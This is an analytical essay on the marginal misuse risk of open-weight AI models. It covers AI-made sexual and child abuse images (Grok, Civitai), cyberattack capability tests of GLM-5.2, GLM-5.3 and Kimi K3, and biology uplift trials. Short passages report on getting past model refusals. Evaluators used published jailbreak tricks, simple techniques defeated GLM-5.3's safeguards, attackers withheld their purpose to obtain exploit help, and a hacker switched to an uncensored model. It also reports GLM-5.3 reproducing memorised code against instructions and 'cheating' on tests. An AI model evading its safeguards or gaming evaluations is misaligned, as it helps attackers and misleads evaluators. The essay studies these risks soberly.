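Many offenders are young. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that after fake sexual images spread through more than 200 South Korean schools, universities and other institutions in 2024, over 80% of the people arrested were teenagers. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 victims.

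### AI-made images of child abuse

In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the 2026 images for which analysts recorded the child's sex.

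These counts are a poor measure of how much material people are making. The Internet Watch Foundation's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the 2025 total 14% above the previous year's, which implies roughly 7,000 still images in 2024. Still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again, and offenders are unlikely to have lost interest for a year. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says the numbers depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that open video models became much more widely available in 2025, which probably accounts for some of the increase in videos.

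Reports from victims depend less on the analysts' choices. Children in the UK can use the Report Remove service to get sexual images of themselves taken down. By October 2026, the service had received more reports of faked or manipulated images than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), a bdnews24 article.

The Internet Watch Foundation calls open models "the tool of choice" for these offenders, because the models run privately and nobody monitors them. On one dark-web forum, its analysts found 202 models adapted for making abuse images, some of them trained on known victims. Offenders there advise each other against using online services such as xAI's chatbot Grok, because the company could identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use them. Monitoring strongly deters this group from using closed services, but not from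 making the images.

### What happened with Grok

The largest known surge of sexualised images of real people came from Grok, a closed model with an account on X, Musk's social network. In late December 2025, users began replying to women's photographs with requests for Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini.

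*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted over 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. It conservatively estimates that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women, or about 200,000 a day. *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports a separate analysis of one day by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or 160,000 a day.

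The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated a higher number. It found that 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from the 11 days between 29 December and 8 January were sexualised. That implies about 3 million of the 4.6 million images reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Because that count is small, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

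Both estimates cover much more than nudity. The Center counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, including men. Its figure of 23,000 images of children is therefore not comparable with the Internet Watch Foundation's figures, which include only images that meet the legal definition of abuse material.

X stopped most of this in two steps. On 8 January it limited image creation through Grok's account to users who paid for certain features, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, the date given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it stopped the account from making images of real people in revealing clothing. By then Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations. Apple also threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to an NBC News headline cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study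 of the technologies behind such images.

The first restriction is informative because it did not change what the model could do. Users had to pay, and paying leaves a record of who they are. Conger and colleagues do not separate the effect of the payment from that of the record, but either way a small increase in c stopped a great many people, as we would expect of idle actors from the invented example.

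### Speed and permanence

The forum that Cui and colleagues studied produced about 590 images and videos a day. At that rate, it would take more than eight years to match the 1.8 million sexualised images of women that Grok posted in nine days. The comparison exaggerates Grok's lead, because the forum's images were explicit and many of Grok's were not, and because much of what people make with open models never appears in public. But the gap is large enough that Grok almost certainly produced sexualised images faster than any single community using open-weight models.

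Abuse of Grok spread quickly because the tool was free and built into a network with a huge audience, and because users got the idea from seeing other people's public results. The quality of its image model had little to do with it. To use an open model at home, someone has to choose one, install it and find a suitable computer. The Internet Watch Foundation notes that this takes more expertise than using Grok, though making illegal images is easier once the model is running.

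The operator of a closed service can also stop misuse quickly. X cut the number of images within days of the peak, whereas Stability AI, which released one of the main families of open-weight image models, cannot do anything about copies on private computers. If people used an open-weight model to make 1,000 images a day and nobody could stop them, they would match Grok's nine-day total in about five years.

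A company's ability to stop its model from producing these images helps only if the company uses it. X acted after a week of public outrage, but its restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still generate sexual content in private. X also could not recall the pictures that people had already saved.

### What open models add

Open-weight image models add a great deal of harm compared with image editing before AI. People could already make fake nudes with photo-editing software, but each one took skill and time, and most people who might have wanted one did not try. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that the marginal risk was considerable, and later evidence from forums and schools supports that judgment.

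How much an open-weight model adds to what closed services already allow depends on the image and the person making it. As long as Grok would put anyone in a bikini for free, an open-weight model added little for someone who wanted only that. It added more for someone who wanted explicit images, and most for people making child abuse images, who avoid closed services because they fear arrest. If X and its competitors tighten their safeguards, open models will account for a larger share of the remaining harm.

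Commercial nudification apps, which are easier to use than a downloaded model, complicate this comparison. Medeiros and colleagues found links to 54 of them in six Reddit communities. If an app runs on an open-weight model, the model's release made the app possible, so the model's developer can't count the app as an independent alternative to the model. The image editors on Hugging Face clearly depend on such models. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested nine models that powered popular editors there, and seven undressed an AI-generated person when asked. They also checked the code of popular demonstrations on the site and found that only 3% screened the images they produced and none screened requests. A host can add those filters because the models run on its own machines.

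The marginal risk of a new release is smaller but still significant when measured against existing open models. Uploads jumped in August 2024 and abuse videos increased in 2025, both at times when better open models appeared. This suggests that better quality attracts more use, but does not prove it.

### Hosting bans and payment firms

Pressure from card companies led to restrictions that complaints had not brought about. Civitai's payment processor cut it off in May 2025, and the site announced that it would pause card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month, Civitai banned all models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* called the site a critical resource for this kind of pornography. Tensor.Art, a similar site, soon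 restricted models of celebrities and pornographic content for the same reason.

Users who had saved copies of the banned models organised an effort to archive them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about one-seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of how companies' choices affect misuse, found that some of these models remained available after later removals.

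Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without consent, but has enforced this policy only partially. In June 2026, Transformer found a user offering more than a dozen adaptations explicitly meant for making fake nudes of women in or near politics, including a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet, sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. The company had removed some similar tools after investigations the year before, but most of the users responsible apparently still had accounts. Since a few people upload so much of this material, closing their accounts would probably achieve more than deleting individual files.

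The ban on Civitai made adaptations harder to find. In December 2024, Civitai received nearly 80 a day. From June to November 2025, Medeiros and colleagues found 156 adaptations, depicting 141 female celebrities, in the forum community they studied, or about one a day. These figures suggest that no public replacement of the same size had appeared, but they do not show that supply fell by 99%, because a forum is not directly comparable to a hosting site and people also share files in private groups.

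After the ban, the models were harder to find but still available, particularly to people who had help. Many forum members directed newcomers to temporary file-sharing services or private chats, and the researchers linked users who taught others to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer began making images. Early in 2026, Cui and colleagues found a forum supplied by thousands of shared models. Nobody has measured whether the total number of images fell after the ban.

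Hosts can enforce a rule when they want to. Civitai had long prohibited realistic models of children and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models suited to making abuse images. Hawkins and colleagues found no realistic models of children on the site, though it hosted tens of thousands of likenesses of adults.

### Criminal law

For years, laws targeted the images but not the tools used to make them. When Transformer published its investigation in June 2026, sharing sexual images without consent was illegal in the UK and the US, but neither had a ban in force on distributing the adaptations. The UK has since made it illegal to adapt or distribute models designed to generate child abuse material, according to bdnews24. In the US, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove fake sexual images, and authorities have seized several sites that hosted them, according to a WIRED article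 reposted on jitendra.co.

On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament approved a broader ban on AI systems that are designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against doing so. It was due to take effect on 2 December, once the EU's member governments had formally adopted it. The safeguards requirement could apply to a service like Grok, which was not designed to make such images but did little to prevent them.

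Laws have so far had little visible effect on people who make sexual images of adults. Medeiros and colleagues found that many forum members knew about the laws and were not worried. Becker found that the chance of conviction usually deters people more than the severity of the punishment. That would explain the lack of worry, since anonymous users of private models have little reason to expect a conviction. People who make child abuse images worry much more, with good reason. In February 2025, police from 19 countries identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests in an operation against a group that distributed child abuse material made entirely with AI. Europol, which supported the operation, said the lack of national laws on such material had made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

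Laws against tools are likely to work best on apps, hosts and payment firms, which can be traced and have income to lose. They are harder to enforce against someone who already has the files and works offline. In the United States, the Constitution may also limit what laws can ban, because a district court has ruled that purely private possession of AI-made abuse images may be protected, though making them is not.

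## Cyberattacks: a test of the predictions in 2026

Breaking into a company's computers takes far more skill than faking a picture of a classmate, and until the summer of 2026 open-weight models could do little of the most skilled work. Then a model that anyone can download came close to one that Anthropic had five months earlier considered too dangerous for general release. Several people had predicted what would follow, and that autumn was an early test.

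### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. During that time, defenders can prepare, and attackers can get that ability only through a service whose provider may notice what they are doing.

The most careful measurement of the lag in hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI first tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a single skill such as finding a flaw in a program. Eighteen of the tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight would normally need an expert with more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, released in June,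 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also put the models into simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack. One network has about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 had, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best when it was new.

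The overall lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open-weight models of January to September 2025. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it had only a few networks to test on. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it failed to keep track of a long task.

The open-weight models were cheaper too. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A criminal who expects to gain thousands of dollars from a break-in will hardly notice the difference between $46 and $85. But someone who wants to try 100 networks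 might accept the weaker V4-Pro to pay $119 instead of the $8,500 that Opus would cost.

The time by which open-weight models lag closed ones can shrink while the gap in ability grows. Closed models improved abruptly in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and in June GLM-5.2 was still far less capable than either. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would soon make the same jump.

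### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

When GLM-5.2 came out, Axios reported that it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 at working through long tasks. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a separate test of its hacking ability by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed it lower, level with Opus 4.6. AISI's narrow tasks gave the same result. On CAISI's 285 difficult security puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, Opus 4.8 48% and GPT-5.5 71%.

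CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used published tricks for getting round refusals. But the model never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), for which CAISI did not mention a malicious purpose. An attacker who doesn't reveal their purpose can therefore get this help from the model as Z.ai released it, and gains little from an uncensored copy.

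UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

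Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits. In 41 tasks, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result an exploit can have. The most capable closed models did so in 20 tasks on average.

### GLM-5.3 before and after its release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained this ability by letting the model practise in controlled environments. Only selected security partners could use the model during the delay. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as the reason for delaying a release.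 Concordia later wrote its risk management framework with Z.ai, so it was not independent of the company.

Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the refusal training could be included in the weights, which Z.ai published on 4 September, three weeks after the announcement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had by then publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the best models.

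In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 seemed better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen, two journalists who covered the launch, report that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly above the 83.8% that Z.ai gave for Anthropic's Mythos 5. In a timed test of building attacks, it completed 130 tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that 50 of the model's 410 attempts to build an exploit succeeded, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but none of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. They conclude that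 GLM-5.3's release significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious people.

Anthropic competes with open-weight models, but tests by two government bodies also support its account of what GLM-5.3 can do. Both used ExploitBench, a public test of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can for each flaw. Japan's results come from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a news report on tests by the country's AI Safety Institute.

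| Model | CAISI | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21–24% | 21% | – |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38% | 33% | – |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 41% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | about 61% | 52% | 54% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | – | – | 78% |

CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 is higher partly because CAISI counted the best of three tries at each task, while Japan's institute allowed one. Both still place GLM-5.3 far above GLM-5.2, and all three scores for GLM-5.3 are within about five points of the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. In Japan's tests, GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level on eight of the 41 flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. Testing all 41 flaws cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per flaw.

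Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the lag for building exploits was about five months. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic study, predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. For building exploits, this happened three and a half months after the prediction.

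Carrying out a complete attack was harder for GLM-5.3. The security company Irregular tested the released version on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose its own route through a simulated network and recover from mistakes. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of the scenarios at least once and refused none. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, but the company had seen closed models begin to make similar progress in December 2025, with GPT-5.2. Open-weight models may therefore still lag further behind closed models on complete attacks than on single exploits.

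### How far to trust the scores

A test can miss a model's abilities. When Japan's institute first tested GLM-5.3, the model scored under 4%, well below its predecessor, and submitted no code for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute corrected its test program's settings, the score rose to 52%. Four weeks earlier, after testing GLM-5.2, the institute had reported that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent.

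Scores can also overstate a model's ability. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs, and discovered that the model had often memorised the original code. Memory played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some it gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular prohibited this. ExploitBench has a similar weakness, since the flaws it uses are public and may have been described in a model's training data. It also tests one part of the browser without the protections that normally surround that part.

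However, Z.ai says it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 real projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). The model could not have memorised flaws that nobody had reported. The simulated networks are a weaker guide to real attacks, because nobody defends them and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms.

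### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it wrote that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said that if the model reached criminals or hostile states "it would be an actual disaster", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos".

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October that the alarm had been exaggerated. By then GLM-5.3, which Lambert considered as capable as Mythos Preview, had been available for a month, and there was little public sign that much had changed. Lambert wrote that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but as part of a trend that was already under way and would have accelerated. Lambert added that people who warned about open weights had in effect made a testable prediction,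 and that it looked set to fail.

Later that month, there was a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, which companies use to manage their code. People began calling it "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were strained, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

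Lambert returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert largely stands by the earlier argument but admits being nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for what is coming. Lambert now expects a period of expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and gives more credit to those in AI safety who had described it that way. The trouble so far had mostly affected companies that run large digital products. Lambert argues that the thefts from cryptocurrency firms are poor evidence of a change because that industry has a very long history of thefts.

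Lambert and the people who gave the warnings disagree less about events than about how to describe them. If break-ins rose sharply but companies survived by working harder, one person could call that "fine" and another could call it "chaos". The claim that little had changed was also made early. An attacker who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September still had to learn to use it, find victims and break in, and the victims then had to notice the attack and report it. A month of calm was therefore weak evidence that the model was harmless.

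Black October is weak evidence of the opposite. A disclosure is a report of a flaw, often made so that the developer can fix it. Disclosures had also been rising since the spring, when no open-weight model was as good as Mythos Preview. In April, 21 prominent organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262% more, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Closed models probably account for much of that increase. Participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders, used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

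### From an exploit to a victim

Publishing a fix reveals that a flaw exists and gives skilled people a good idea of where it is, so anyone who has not yet installed the fix becomes easier to attack. Security specialists call the time between a fix being published and users installing it the patch gap. Attackers used to need scarce expertise to build an exploit in that time. Anthropic's June 2026 study *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent fixes to the Firefox browser and 21 to the core of Windows. The model built eight working exploits from each set without help.

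Epoch AI has since shown that an open-weight model can also attack a real browser. In its work on the patch gap, which Lambert quotes, it used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. But Lambert points out that an attacker still has to get people to visit the website. Anthropic lists other things an attacker has to do besides developing an exploit, including finding targets and avoiding detection. A thief also has to turn what they steal into money.

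The number of victims depends on all these steps:

victims = people targeted × share who visit × share without the fix × share with something worth stealing

Suppose an attacker sends a link to 10,000 people, 5% of them open it, 20% of those have not installed the fix, and 10% of those have files worth taking. The attacker gets ten victims. Without a working exploit there would be none, so an attacker who could not build one gains all ten from a model that supplies it. Once the exploit works, a more capable model adds victims only if it also helps with the other steps. If only 10% of those who opened the link had not installed the fix, the attacker would get five victims, however good the model was at writing exploits.

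This helps explain why scores could jump in August without an immediate disaster. It is less reassuring about skilled criminals, who already know how to do the rest, or about attacks on servers, which do not need anyone to open a link.

### The attacks that followed

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

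According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

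These figures count against the claim that little would happen, but they do not measure the effect of GLM-5.3. Its weights came out in September, when the British rise began, but so many flaws became public in the same period that attackers had more openings whichever model they used. A single attack can also lead to hundreds of breach reports, because each company served by a hacked supplier may file one. The Japanese comparison is with the spring, so it does not show whether the increase began before or after GLM-5.3 was released.

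### Modified models, resold access or neither

Modified open-weight models are the least likely cause of the rise. Uncensored copies of GLM-5.3 exist, and at least one hacker has switched to an uncensored model after a refusal. But GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 helped to build exploits without modification, GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios, and simple techniques usually got past the safeguards it had, so most attackers would have had little reason to modify these models. OpenAI also failed to make gpt-oss much better at hacking through further training, which suggests that an attacker gains more by waiting for the next release than by retraining the last one.

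Unmodified open-weight models probably contributed more to cyberattacks than modified ones. The British centre lists them as one of two sources of AI that attackers were using. They are cheap, and no developer monitors what people do with a private copy. Japan's institute mentions reports of attackers running open-weight models on hijacked cloud machines, so that the victim paid for the computing.

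Resold access to closed models is the centre's other source. Criminals were buying stolen or discounted accounts well before GLM-5.3 came out, and a closed model had already done most of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign. If open-weight models disappeared, some of their users would buy this access instead, so even an exact count of attacks with open-weight models would overstate what those models add. Attackers who switched would be worse off, though, because a provider can notice them and close the account.

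Some of the increase may be unrelated to AI. Criminals could break into unpatched systems before language models existed, and if the centre is right that basic precautions would have stopped nearly every attack, many victims were probably already exposed.

Nobody has published a breakdown of how many of the autumn's attacks came from each of these sources. The evidence supports the claim that open-weight models helped make attacks cheaper and more persistent, but not that they were behind most of the 830 Japanese reports. It also gives no reason to attribute more than a small share of those reports to modified models.

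### What defenders gained, and from how long a head start

Defenders have used the same abilities on a large scale. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model did not find entirely new kinds of flaw. Open-weight models extend this help to people Anthropic would not have selected. Z.ai launched a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, and a WIRED story reposted on traeai says the model could help companies look for them more cheaply. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit.

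Finding a flaw protects users only after a developer has written a fix and they have installed it. AI has sped up finding flaws more than writing or installing fixes. According to The Next Web, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A fix can do this once people have installed it, but an attacker can use a new exploit as soon as it works, while a hospital may have to test an update for weeks before installing it.

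A head start lets defenders do some of this slow work first. Suppose they deal with half of the remaining dangerous flaws every h months. After a head start of d months, the share left is

2^(−d/h)

If h is two months, a three-week head start leaves about 79% of the flaws open, and a five-month head start leaves about 18%. Selected defenders had access to Mythos Preview nearly five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. Z.ai's three-week delay came at the end of that period, and at this invented rate it would have cut the share of flaws still open from about 23% to 18%. That is a useful reduction for a short wait, but most of the total reduction came from the earlier months.

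The real benefit was probably smaller. Only selected organisations had Mythos Preview, and many small companies and public bodies were not part of the programme. Fixes also create a patch gap. If defenders publish thousands of fixes and users are slow to install them, attackers who later get a capable model can use those fixes to find flaws in systems that have not been updated. A head start is therefore most useful when it gives developers enough time to write fixes and users enough time to install them.

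Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. An open-weight developer could wait longer than Z.ai did before releasing the weights, but once it releases them it can no longer control who uses the model. AISI's lag of four to seven months is also only an average, so the warning time for a specific skill could be shorter, particularly if a developer trains for that skill as Z.ai did.

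Uren argues on Lawfare that governments should prepare for everyone being able to run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desk, and worry less about guardrails and export bans. The advice to prepare is sound, given how quickly GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview. But the need to prepare is also the best argument for delaying a release, since preparation takes time. Japan's institute suggests one way to use that time, which is for companies to consider what new models have exploited when they decide which flaws to fix first. It has not yet tested whether this improves their decisions.

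### New criminals or busier ones

In the invented example, almost all the extra harm came from idle actors who began to offend once it cost them only $10. That pattern fits fake sexual images well. Hacking may be different, because an exploit or a helpful model does only some of the work, and a beginner still can't do the rest.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects the main gains to go to criminals who are already in business. They can already buy access to hacked networks, rent tools and launder payments. No single task holds most of them back, Saxe argues, but a private AI agent could help with many tasks at once, so that one person manages a team of agents instead of doing each break-in by hand. The simple model gave each person one attempt, and this effect requires another term:

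successes = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success

Suppose 100 established gangs each make 20 attempts a month and succeed in one out of ten, for 200 successes. If AI lets each gang make 60 attempts at the same success rate, the total rises to 600. A thousand newcomers who each try once, with a success rate of one in a hundred, add only ten. To match the gangs' extra 400 successes, newcomers would have to make 40,000 attempts.

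The British description of faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks of familiar kinds is what one would expect if existing criminals were doing more. The use of hijacked cloud machines also fits, because hijacking them already takes hacking skill. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary home computer, so a beginner would have to rent hardware or find a service that hosts the model.

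There are also newcomers. The French-speaking activist who attacked 42 organisations worked alone, and two members of the group that Anthropic traced to Changsha were undergraduates, though all of them used closed models. Automated tools could also make a beginner's attacks look persistent. Most of the rise is more likely to come from established criminals doing more than from newcomers, but the figures can't confirm this because they count attacks and breaches, not the people responsible.

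If that explanation is right, the refusals that deter casual users of image models will do little to reduce hacking. Police would have fewer people to pursue than if thousands of beginners had joined in, and a better chance of recognising them. Even so, Lawfare compares operations against cybercriminals to mowing the lawn, which has to be done repeatedly. In one such operation, police from several countries disrupted a network that had used hacked websites to spread malicious software disguised as updates.

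## Biological weapons: rare intent, high skill, extreme harm

Very few people want to start an epidemic, and most of those people lack the ability. Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work that most beginners fail at, whereas anyone can use an image model to humiliate a classmate. But one success could kill millions, so even a small increase in the chance of success matters.

### Knowledge, skill and materials

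An attacker needs written knowledge, practical laboratory skill, and materials and equipment, and having one does not provide the others. Someone can understand a published method and still fail to keep cells alive in a dish, and a trained biologist may have nowhere to work in secret. Anyone who did make something dangerous would still have to spread it.

Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of arriving at a sound plan, a 5% chance of then doing the laboratory work correctly, and a 10% chance of getting the materials without anyone stopping them. The chance of managing all three is

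0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1%

If a model makes a sound plan four times as likely and successful laboratory work 1.4 times as likely, the chance of success rises 5.6 times, from 0.1% to 0.56%. It stays low because materials are difficult to get. If a successful attack would kill a million people, the model adds 4,600 expected deaths per attempt.

A modified model mainly makes written knowledge easier to acquire. It can also help with practical skill by explaining what probably went wrong in an experiment, but it can't do the physical work or supply a laboratory.

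Researchers disagree about how much the need for practical skill protects against misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in the SecureBio article *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, whereas diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. But most of those graduates had teachers and working laboratories, and did not have to hide what they were doing.

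### Trials on paper

The first controlled trials found that access to a language model had little effect. In 2023, RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some without, and reported in January 2024 that it found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students, giving some GPT-4 and the web and the others only the web. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such trials, lists OpenAI's result as at most a mild improvement that was not statistically significant. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested date from 2023.

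Later models helped people more with written work. In a trial of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, also listed in the comparison, people using the models scored 2.53 and 1.70 times as high as people without them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who wrote the threat-actor study) describes a trial in which novices attempted eight sets of computer-based biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have.

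Experts can benefit too. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans had flaws. There are far fewer experts than novices, but experts already have the practical skill that a model cannot easily provide.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest test of whether this help carries over to laboratory work took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025 and is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and language models (77). Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants tried to complete five tasks that together resembled making a virus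 from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received training only in safety and in how to use language models, and had to work out which supplies they needed.

Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with them and 55.3% without, though this difference could be due to chance. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (the model makes success less likely) to 2.62.

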